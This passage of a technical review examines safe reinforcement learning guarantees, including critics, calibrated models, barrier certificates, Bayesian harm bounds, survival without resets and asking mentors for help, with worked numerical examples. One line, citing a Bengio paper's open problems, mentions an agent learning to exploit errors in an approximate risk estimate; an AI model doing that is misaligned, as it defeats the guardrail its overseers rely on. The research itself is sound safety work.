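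These tests start from the normal starting states, but a backup policy usually takes over mid-episode, in states that the learner has reached. Those states change as the learner changes, even if the backup policy doesn't. Daneshmand and colleagues recorded the states in which two versions of their learner handed over control of the ant, and replayed the same recovery policy from each set. It prevented a fall in 91.3% of cases from one set and 70.4% from the other. The figures come from one training run per version, so the size of the gap may vary, but they show that a success rate measured before training can become outdated. A designer would have to repeat the test with new handover states as training proceeds.

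## Bounded error in a model of the environment

A model of the environment predicts only the next state after an action, so it doesn't go out of date when the learner's policy changes, as a critic or a test of a backup policy can. Its prediction for hurrying across the seventh cell stays correct as long as the walkway doesn't change. Some guarantees therefore assume an accurate model instead of an accurate critic, and the methods they cover find dangerous actions by using the model to look ahead.

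Small errors in the model add up over a run. If the predicted and true distributions over the next state never differ by more than ε in total variation, the predicted failure probability of any policy over T steps is wrong by at most T·ε. With 500 steps, an ε of 0.0001 allows an error of up to five percentage points.

Total variation is not a useful measure of model error in a deterministic environment with continuous positions, because a prediction that is off by even a millimetre is at the maximum distance of 1. Theorems for such environments instead assume a calibrated model. For every state and action, a calibrated model predicts a range of next states that contains the true one.

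### Failure within H* steps

Thomas and colleagues build their guarantee on a calibrated model. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. The designer supplies the failure states but doesn't have to know which states are irrecoverable. Instead, the proof assumes that a failure always follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H* is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a halt.

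The method changes the reward so that failing never pays. After a failure, the agent stays in the failure state and receives −C at every later step, where C is a fixed penalty (not the failure indicator C(s)). An action is unsafe if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H* steps and the penalty from then on, for a discounted total of

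(r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, so even at the minimum reward r_min it can collect r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore worth more whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 for H* = 10 and about 151 for H* = 500. Strictly, the exponent should be H* + 1, because the assumption counts steps from the irrecoverable state and the agent needs one more step to get there. This raises the two figures to 0.12 and 153. Because the agent keeps receiving the penalty forever, even a penalty of 0.12 adds up to a discounted total of 12.

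The penalty grows so quickly because discounting shrinks a distant loss. A drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining battery might stay in the air for another 2,000 steps, and C would then have to exceed 500 million.

If the designer underestimates H*, the agent may choose the fatal action. Suppose C is 0.12, but one action leads to failure only after 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 at each step until then. Its total value is 59. A safe alternative that earns 0.5 per step forever has a value of 50, so the best policy under this reward takes the fatal action.

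### What a pessimistic forecast can prove

The agent can't calculate these values exactly, because it has only a learned model. Thomas and colleagues therefore define a pessimistic version of the Bellman update, which they call the Bellmin operator:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · min_s′ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The minimum runs over every next state s′ in the model's predicted range, so the update uses the worst outcome the model allows, followed by the best action. Repeated updates converge to a single solution. If the model is calibrated, the range includes the true next state, so the pessimistic value of an action is never higher than its true value.

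Theorem 3.1 shows that if at least one action in a state has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, then the action with the highest pessimistic value in that state is safe. The choice of C ensures that every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is also below that threshold and can't be the highest.

The theorem needs this condition because calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that includes every state in its predicted range after every action is perfectly calibrated. Under that model, though, any action might lead straight to a failure, so every pessimistic value is negative and the theorem never applies. Thomas and colleagues expect the same problem in states far from the agent's data, where a calibrated range has to be wide. They consider it plausible that the condition holds in states the agent has already visited.

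The condition can also hold in one state and fail in the next. Suppose r_min is 0 and an action has a pessimistic value of 0.5, including an immediate reward of 1. The best pessimistic value in the next state may then be as low as about −0.5. The agent has reached a safe state, but the theorem no longer guarantees that any action there is safe, and the method has no backup policy.

The proof also assumes that the environment is deterministic. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, in which an action counts as dangerous if even the safest later behaviour fails with probability at least p. They assume that every dangerous action leads to a failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula produces a usable penalty only if q·γ^H is greater than p. However, they also note that q can't exceed p, so the formula can't produce a usable penalty, and that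 no other penalty works either. If one action's risk of failure is just below p and another's is just above it, a difference in reward can always outweigh the tiny difference in risk.

The extension can work when safe and dangerous actions differ clearly in their probability of failure. On the walkway, creeping never causes a fall and hurrying causes one with probability 0.4%, so p can be close to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula then requires a penalty of about 250 per step, compared with about 0.01 when a dangerous action is certain to cause failure immediately.

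### What the working algorithms use

The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested differs from the one in the theorem. It first collects data with a random policy, before it has a model. It then trains several neural networks to predict the next state and picks one at random for each simulated step. Thomas and colleagues tried looking five and ten steps ahead and chose ten because it worked slightly better, but the true H* is unknown.

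Most importantly, the algorithm averages the networks' predictions instead of taking the minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that uses the average. Thomas and colleagues found that the minimum was probably too conservative and hampered exploration. Suppose four of five networks predict that an action is worth 50, and the fifth predicts an immediate failure worth −12. The minimum is −12, which would deter the agent, but the average is 37.6.

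Thomas and colleagues plot violations against reward without stating totals, so it is hard to quantify their method's advantage over agents with safety critics. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) tested a related method, CRABS. They ran it four times on each of four balancing tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, and it had no violations. On the simple pendulum, the earlier methods, which included SQRL and *Recovery RL*, needed at least 80 unsafe runs. That count excludes the unsafe examples in the 40,000 steps of recorded data that SQRL and *Recovery RL* received beforehand.

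CRABS had its own advantages because it started from a safe policy and knew which states were failures. It earned reasonable rewards on every task, though an ordinary algorithm without safety constraints earned more on two of them.

CRABS doesn't need to assume a value for H*. It learns a function h, called a barrier certificate, that has to meet three requirements:

- h is zero or more in the starting state.
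- h is negative in every failure state.
- If h is zero or more in a state, it is also zero or more in every next state that the model predicts as possible under the current policy.

If the model is calibrated, an agent that follows this policy can never reach a state where h is negative, so it never fails. Unlike the condition in Theorem 3.1, this one carries over from each state to the next. To explore, the agent considers variations on the policy's action and executes one only if h is at least zero in every predicted next state. If none passes, it takes the policy's action.

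The formula for h ensures that the first two requirements hold. The algorithm checks the third by searching for states that break it and retrains h on them, but the search can miss some. Luo and Ma state that they don't aim for a full formal guarantee.

They also say that obtaining a provably calibrated model is a challenging open question, especially when the data change. CRABS approximates the range with the list of next states that its networks predict. By the strict definition, such a list is almost never calibrated. If five networks predict that a pole will tilt by 3.1, 3.2, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5 degrees and it tilts by 3.25, the true outcome isn't on the list. The method can still work if h varies little between nearby states, but the proof doesn't include that step.

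The tasks had only two to four state dimensions. Luo and Ma report that an accurate and calibrated model became harder to learn with more dimensions, even for the kinds of states already in the training data.

### Proving calibration from smoothness

Proofs of calibration exist for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from similar past measurements. Each prediction has a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. A formula called the kernel specifies how similar the outcomes in two situations should be.

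Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the environment's behaviour into a known approximate model and an unknown error, which a Gaussian process learns. Their premise is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within w standard deviations of the prediction for all states and actions, at every stage of learning. They satisfy it with

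w = B + 4ν·√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here ν is a known limit on the measurement noise, and I is the largest amount of information that the measurements so far could provide about the unknown error. B is an upper limit on the error's norm, which is larger for functions that are large or change quickly. The designer has to supply B.

For example, with B = 1, ν = 0.1, I = 10 and δ = 5%, w is about 2.5. If the true norm is 5, w should be about 6.5, so the intervals computed with B = 1 are less than half as wide as the proof requires. Collecting more data shrinks the standard deviations but doesn't correct B.

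Smoothness is a strong assumption for a machine that touches things. With the usual continuous kernels, a function with a sudden jump has no finite norm, so no value of B is large enough. A plank that bends steadily under load fits the assumption only until it snaps. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general without further assumptions, because a slight change in policy can drastically change how a discontinuous system behaves.

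Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety with a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step takes the system lower, it stays in the bowl and eventually settles at the bottom. A computer can't check every point of a continuous space, so they check a grid. At each grid point, the function must fall by at least L times the grid spacing, where L comes from limits on how quickly the environment, the policy and the function can change. The designer has to know these limits too, or safe overestimates of them. With 100 values per dimension, the grid for a two-dimensional pendulum has 10,000 points, but the grid for a twelve-dimensional system would have 10²⁴.

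In a simulated test, the starting model of the pendulum had the wrong mass and no friction. With 50 data points, the agent improved its policy and enlarged the region it could prove safe, and the pendulum never fell over. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the formula for w with a fixed value of 2, because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. They note that the guarantee then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. An interval of two standard deviations contains a normally distributed value 95% of the time, so for 100 unrelated states, the chance that all the intervals are correct is only about 1%. Neighbouring states are related, so the true chance is higher, but nobody calculated it.

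### Checking a policy against sampled models

Even with a valid range, the worst environment within it is usually too hard to compute. Vignola and colleagues avoid this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by drawing M complete models at random from a Gaussian process. They accept a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit by a safety margin in every one of the M models. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close enough to the true environment that a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality.

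The proof still needs most of the earlier premises. The designer has to know the kernel, the limit B, and an approximate model that differs from the true environment by at most B. The noise has to be Gaussian, and some policy must stay below the cost limit by a margin Δ in every environment that B allows. Vignola and colleagues suggest getting the approximate model from recorded data or a simulator and using B to cover the gap between that model and reality, but the designer still needs some basis for choosing a meaningful value of B.

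Lemma 2 says how many models are enough:

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−d·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

Here d is the number of state dimensions and ζ is how close the best sample must be to the truth. The term φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even without φ(ζ), M depends heavily on B. With d = 4 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 21 models for B = 1 and about 197 million for B = 3. A designer who wrongly assumes B = 1 would draw far too few models, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

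At least one sampled model must also be extremely close to the true environment. For the safety margin to fit within Δ, ζ must be below ν·Δ/(√d·T²·C_max), where ν is now the standard deviation of the noise, T is the episode length and C_max is the largest cost per step. For a failure indicator with T = 100, d = 4, ν = 0.1 and Δ equal to one percentage point, that model must match the true environment to within 0.00000005 everywhere. Less noise makes the requirement stricter, because the proof relies on noise to blur the difference between two similar environments.

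Vignola and colleagues call the bound on M conservative and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. In two simulated swing-up tasks, their agent stayed within the cost limit at every iteration over five runs. When they checked the constraint only against the average model, the agent violated it in both tasks. On the real race car, where the agent makes 60 decisions per second, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and prepared it with recorded drives. The car stayed within the limit in three runs, while a version that used only the ensemble's average cost estimate incurred higher costs. These comparisons favour checking several models separately over averaging them, as Thomas and colleagues do, but they don't show that any of the sampled models was close to the real environment.

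### The Bayesian harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the range of next states with a list of theories. Each theory is a complete account of how the environment produces observations and harm. The system gives each theory a prior weight before seeing any data, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours theories that predicted the data well. A guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

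The system ranks theories by their current weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Proposition 4.5 states that if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm from any action never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This holds even if the agent's own choices affect the data.

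The data come from the true theory, so they rarely lower its weight by much. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory remains among the plausible theories, and the most pessimistic estimate among them is at least as high as the true one. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Proposition 3.3 shows that a single cautious theory is eventually enough, but it doesn't give the number of observations needed.

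The list of theories has to contain the true one, just as a calibrated model has to contain the truth. Suppose every theory assigns the same risk to all ten cells of the walkway, and the agent has hurried across the first nine thousands of times. The plausible theories will all put the risk of the tenth at about 0.4%. If its plank is rotten and the true risk is 50%, even the most pessimistic of them underestimates it by a factor of more than 100. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weights settle on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. But a theory can predict the data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one action that causes harm.

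A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. The list contained 1,024 equally weighted theories of the game, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. When α was large, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, even though it overestimated the harm of actions in general more often than the guarantee required.

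Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

One of the co-authors anticipates the main criticism in a forum post with the same title, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*. The criticism is that conservative rules are easy to write once a system can compute the right weights and harm estimates, and that building such a system is the hard part. The co-author agrees, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" instead of a formal proof of safety. The paper lists related open problems, including excessive caution, the amount of computation the weights require, and the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in an approximate risk estimate.

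*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same research programme, drops the claim about the true environment. It defines danger by the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would calculate from the available data, and its theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous by this definition. The paper states that these probabilities can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and that its theorems don't settle whether the probabilities reflect the relevant hazards. In the walkway example, an ideal Bayesian with the same theories would also put the risk of the rotten plank at about 0.4%, and the agent would fall half the time if it relied on a predictor that honestly reported this figure.

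### What prediction tests can show

Calibration is a claim about every state and action, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose a model predicts that a step will move a robot between 48 and 52 cm, and the measured distance is 55 cm. If the measurement error is at most 1 cm, the model isn't calibrated. If the measurement error has no upper limit, refuting the claim takes more than one miss but is still possible.

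As with a critic's worst-case error, no number of passed tests can establish calibration without further assumptions. Even if 10,000 test steps all end within the predicted range, the model could miss on 0.03% of similar steps. If misses were independent, 14% of 500-step episodes would then contain at least one. On the two walkways with the untried plank, a model that predicts the plank will hold passes every test on both walkways until the agent steps on the plank.

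Smoothness assumptions extend the test results to untested states, but checking those assumptions raises the same problem. With noise-free measurements, a designer can calculate the smallest norm that any function passing through them could have. The true norm can't be lower, so data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the true function might change sharply between two measurements. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* uses the same asymmetry to argue against relying only on safety tests of AI systems, since tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out.

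The agent can still use a miss as an alarm, stopping exploration and handing control to a backup policy as soon as a measured state falls outside the predicted range. This works if the agent can recover after the first miss. An agent crossing a plank can recover if the plank bends more than predicted, but if the plank snaps without bending first, the agent is already falling when it detects the miss.

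## Resets and irreversible failures

An agent that has fallen can still learn from the fall if someone puts it back at the start. In the algorithm of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, for example, a failure ends the episode and the next one begins. Most of the theorems so far bound a failure probability per episode or a total over many episodes, so they assume that another episode follows each failure. If a fall destroys the robot, no episode follows, and the relevant probability is that of finishing all of training without a failure.

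### From failure rates to survival

Let p_t be the probability of failing in episode t, given no failure in any earlier episode. The probability of surviving n episodes is then

(1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p_n)

The table shows the results for four ways p_t might change during training. The expected totals assume a reset after every failure and the same rates afterwards.

| Failure probability in episode t | Expected failures in 10,000 episodes | Survival over 100 episodes | Survival over 10,000 episodes |
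|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 300 | 4.8% | Practically zero |
| 0.03/√t | 6.0 | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.03/t | 0.29 | 85.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.03/t² | 0.05 | 95.2% | 95.1% |

In the second row, total failures grow with the square root of the number of episodes, as in Theorem 3 of *Conservative Safety Critics*. The average failure rate therefore falls towards zero, but the agent still almost certainly fails at some point. In the third row, the chance of survival falls slowly, to 65% after a million episodes, but it also eventually approaches zero. It levels off above zero only in the last row.

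The probability of survival is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities p_t, and at most e to the power of minus that sum. An agent therefore has some chance of never failing exactly when the infinite sum is finite and no single p_t is 1. For survival to be likely, the sum must also be small. If p_t is 0.5/t², for example, the sum is 0.82 and the probability of survival is only 36%. A sum of 5% or less guarantees at least 95% survival, and a sum above 5.13% rules it out.

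No design can reduce the sum of per-episode failure probabilities to zero. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* illustrates this with cosmic rays, which could in principle flip every relevant bit in a computer's memory. If such accidents have a constant probability per episode, however small, the infinite sum diverges. A designer therefore has to choose a finite training length and a total risk to accept over it.

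The rates in the formula also have to describe agents that have never failed. Suppose an agent fails in 3% of episodes until its first failure, learns from it, and never fails again. This is close to ideal with resets, but without them the agent's chance of surviving 100 episodes is 4.8%, the same as for an agent that never learns. A falling failure rate in training with resets is therefore weak evidence about survival without them, since much of the improvement may come from failures that an agent without resets could not have learned from.

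### What the published bounds give

A constant limit χ on the probability of failure per episode allows the probability of survival to fall with each episode, as in the first row of the table. For an agent to survive 10,000 episodes with 95% probability, χ has to be about five in a million. In the bound of Wagener and colleagues with γ = 0.99, σ + η would then have to be at most five in 100 million, even with a backup policy that never fails. The bound would still cover only discounted failures.

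The "zero violation" of Liu and colleagues and the stricter totals of Müller and colleagues and of Stradi and colleagues also allow failures up to the limit in every episode, so they don't prevent this decline. The limit of Vignola and colleagues doesn't prevent it either, because it caps only expected cost.

A designer could make χ shrink faster, for instance as 0.03/t². The tolerance in episode 100 would then be three in a million, and the agent would have to complete about a million more episodes without a failure to confirm that a policy meets it.

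Bounds on total failures remain useful when a designer can tolerate a few, for example when spare robots can replace broken ones. Spares don't help if a failure injures a person. With a failure rate of 0.03/√t in episode t and ten spare robots, training would get through all 10,000 episodes about 96% of the time, as long as the failure rate follows the same schedule after each replacement.

Only theorems that cover every step of training together limit the chance that any failure occurs. Among these, the results of Bennett and colleagues rely on correct safety labels, those of Oh and colleagues on a perfect filter, and those of Berkenkamp and colleagues on a calibrated model.

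### Exploring only where return is possible

Another approach is to avoid states from which the agent can't return. Most theorems about efficient exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the agent had done any reasonable exploration. They instead require the agent to remain able to return to its starting state.

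In one definition of safe exploration, someone recalls the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level 98% if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least 98%. This probability is averaged over chance events and over the agent's belief about which environment it is in.

The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose two planks lead home and exactly one is sound, but the agent doesn't know which. A safe route exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

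Moldovan and Abbeel prove in Theorem 1 that deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Their Theorem 2 gives a computable lower bound by replacing the uncertain environment with an average one and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

The penalty is necessary because averaging the possible environments turns uncertainty about a fixed fact into randomness that is redrawn on each attempt. Suppose a passage home is permanently open with probability 80% and permanently blocked otherwise. In the average environment, each attempt to get through succeeds 80% of the time, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home eventually. The penalty lowers the estimated probability of return to 60%. This is safe but pessimistic, since it implies a 40% chance of being stranded when the true chance is 20%.

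Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that can descend steep slopes but not climb them. The rover had 15,000 steps to explore two square kilometres, and they measured progress by how much it reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 98% and 35,975 at 70%. Without the constraint to preserve a way back, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and the reduction was only 3,214, so the constraint helped exploration.

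The guarantee depends on the agent's prior belief, so the agent can still get trapped if it wrongly believes a passage is open. The published algorithm also replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the risk can accumulate. If 50 successive plans each used the full 2% allowance, the chance of getting back through all of them could be as low as 36%.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) obtains a guarantee for the whole exploration by assuming more. The agent knows where every action leads, and outcomes are deterministic. It doesn't know each state's safety score, which must stay above a threshold, but it knows a limit L on how quickly the score can change between neighbouring states. It also starts from a set of states known to be safe.

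The agent enters a new state only if three conditions hold:

- Its measurements of nearby states imply that the new state's score is above the threshold.
- It can reach the new state from the states it already considers safe.
- It can get back to them through states that also pass the first test.

If a plank's strength is at least 5 units above the threshold and can change by at most 2 units per cell, the next two cells pass the first test. A safe ledge that the agent could drop onto but not climb back from fails the third test.

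Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent never visits an unsafe state, never gets stuck, and eventually explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This is a survival guarantee, unlike a per-episode limit, but it depends on the smoothness assumption discussed earlier.

### Learning to get back

When an agent doesn't know in advance how to return to its starting state, it can try to learn. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, earns reward for returning the environment to its starting state. If a successful return earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the reset policy's critic estimates the probability of returning after a given action. When the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before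 the agent executes that action.

In a simulated task with a puck that the robot could knock out of reach, the agent needed half as many manual resets as an ordinary learner to earn the same reward. In another task, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the agent needed about a tenth as many. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

The method still needs manual resets, because an inexperienced reset policy can miss a dangerous state. Eysenbach and colleagues assume only that some policy can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward, and they prove no bound on failures. If each manual reset means a wrecked robot, cutting resets from 100 to 10 doesn't make a robot likely to survive training. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train agents to detect and avoid irreversible states and to call for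 help when they enter one. Their agents learned with fewer interventions than existing methods required, but they also get help only after the mistake.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measures how such methods perform as mistakes become harder to undo. In one of its tasks, a point-like robot must pass a region that pulls it inwards more strongly than its motors can push, so a reset policy can't learn to escape. As the region grew, agents trained with *Leave no Trace* and *Recovery RL* were trapped more often. At the largest size, nearly every run with *Leave no Trace* ended in the trap.

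A simulated robot arm that moved objects on a table showed the same pattern. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets. It stayed at zero for agents trained with resets. When Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often, but no run could end with an object out of reach because the arm could retrieve anything on the shelf. The equal number of falls shows that the shelf made the agents' mistakes recoverable but did not prevent them.

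### A proof of both safety and return

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) proves a guarantee about returning to a region where a reset is feasible, for systems with unknown random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The learner chooses among controls, which are preset rules for steering the system during a run. It starts with at least one control known to be safe and one known to end in the reset region. From the recorded runs, it estimates how likely other controls are to stay safe and how likely they are to end in the reset region. It tries a new control only if conservative estimates of both probabilities are high enough.

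Under Theorem 5.1, every control the learner tries meets both the safety and return requirements. With thresholds of 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of being in the safe region at each moment of a run, and at least a 90% chance of ending in the reset region. The proof requires the probabilities of different states to vary smoothly with the control and time. The learner also needs upper limits on how sharply the safety and return probabilities can vary.

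The safety requirement applies to each moment separately. Suppose a drone meets ten gusts, each with an independent 10% chance of pushing it briefly out of the safe region. The drone is safe with probability 90% at every moment, but it stays in the region for the whole flight only 35% of the time. If leaving the region destroyed the drone, this gap would disappear, because a drone that is intact at the end must have been safe throughout. But wrecked drones stay where they crash, and this accumulation conflicts with the smoothness assumption.

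The return requirement applies to each run separately. If every run has a 90% chance of ending in the reset region, the first 22 runs have about a 10% chance of all ending there. The method needs many more runs than that. In Brogat-Motte and colleagues' example for their theorem, a learner that tries N controls repeats each about N³ times, ignoring constants. For 1,000 controls, that is a billion runs each. Every run has to start afresh from the same distribution, even after a failed return. The theorem therefore limits how often the system misses the reset region, but collecting the data still depends on someone restarting the system after each miss.

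### Delegating risky actions

An agent can also learn about a danger from someone who already knows about it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent that can let an advisor act in the environment in its place at any step. The aim is to avoid traps, which are states from which the agent can never make up the lost reward.

Common definitions of regret don't capture the harm of such traps. One version compares the agent with the best policy in each episode but takes the agent's earlier actions as given. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy could do better, so it accrues no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

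The theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes a best long-term action with probability greater than some q. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it, and the true hypothesis must be on the list.

The agent samples a hypothesis from its current belief and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If not, it delegates to the advisor. Because the advisor never enters traps, any action it might take is safe. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after wrongly discarding the true hypothesis, which the algorithm makes unlikely.

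Corollary 1 bounds the expected loss, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible total reward, by

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/q + |A|) · (b + 1)]^¼ · (1 − γ)^¼

Here |A| is the number of actions, b measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be, and C is an unspecified constant. The loss shrinks as γ approaches 1, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). With ten hypotheses, two actions and q = 10%, the bound falls to 1% only at a horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, even if C is 1 and b is zero.

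Unlike an imitator, this agent can become much better than its advisor, even if the advisor rarely chooses the best action. But the advisor has to be perfectly safe. A comment on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes a version that allows the advisor a small chance of losing long-term value.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model the probability of survival directly in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor considers right. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

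Regret here is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's, with the mentor judged in the situations the agent encountered. The usual standard in learning theory is that average regret per step goes to zero. An agent can meet this standard, with a falling failure rate, and still almost certainly fail. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as T grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

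Theorem 4.1 shows that no algorithm can achieve this in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. A mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

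Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. On at least 90% of the remaining steps, it acts in sections where it has never asked, and it guesses wrong on about half of those steps. If the average wrong guess carries a risk of 0.0025%, which the proof's construction permits, about 450,000 such guesses reduce the agent's chance of survival to roughly 0.001%.

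The positive result, Theorem 5.2, needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, the mentor's advice applies to similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

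The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and raises the weight of those that predict the mentor's answers correctly. It also asks for help whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each. With n numbers describing a situation, the total regret is at most proportional to

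T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, this is about 1% with n = 1 and a million steps, and the agent asks for help on about 10% of the steps. With n = 4, reaching 1% takes 10¹⁸ steps. The algorithm uses the planned length T to decide what counts as unfamiliar, so an agent that expects a longer run asks for help over smaller differences. The decline therefore doesn't mean that an agent becomes safer as a run goes on.

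The mentor needn't be optimal, but the theorem guarantees the agent little more than the mentor's own chance of survival. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks for help, and safe in whatever situations the agent has reached.

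### High reward in a single life

Survival alone is a modest goal, since an agent on the walkway can survive by refusing to move. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, which presents the same dilemma as the untried plank, one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever.

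This sequel measures the agent's regret against a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows a separate path. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore accumulates regret at every later step.

Theorem 8 shows that if an algorithm avoids catastrophe well enough in the earlier sense, it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the total increase in risk over T steps is at most R, the total loss of reward is at most (T + 1)·R. The increase in risk also bounds how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, so if each step gives at most 1 unit of reward, the drift lowers reward by at most R per step.

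Theorem 10 combines this with the earlier algorithm. The total loss of reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss and the share of steps with a question go to zero. With n = 4, it again takes about 10²⁰ steps to bring the average loss down to 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as barely better than linear growth when n is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

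They also say the hardest premise to meet would be that the agent measures perfectly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. A rotten plank that looks sound would go undetected, as it would with the coverage checks discussed earlier.

### When a reset can be checked

A simulator can certainly be reset, because the program can save a state and load it again. Researchers can also use saved states to test whether the agent could have recovered by itself. Shaik and Venkataraman save the state, try recovery routines suited to the task, and then restore the state. If one of the routines succeeds, the agent can recover, at least in the simulator. If all of them fail, a better routine might still exist, so the label "irreversible" is less certain than "recoverable".

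On real hardware, a designer can test resets after a successful episode by performing them, such as walking the robot back to the start. The designer can also stage some failures, such as tipping the robot over on a mat to see whether it can stand up. Neither test covers a fall from full height, which might break the robot. Without a spare robot, the designer can only assume that a reset is possible after such failures.

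A reset may also be possible only at certain times. Brogat-Motte and colleagues give the example of a batch chemical reactor, which operators can often reset only before irreversible reactions have begun. They say drones and driving robots can usually be reset, at least during training. After deployment, there may be nobody nearby to reset the machine.

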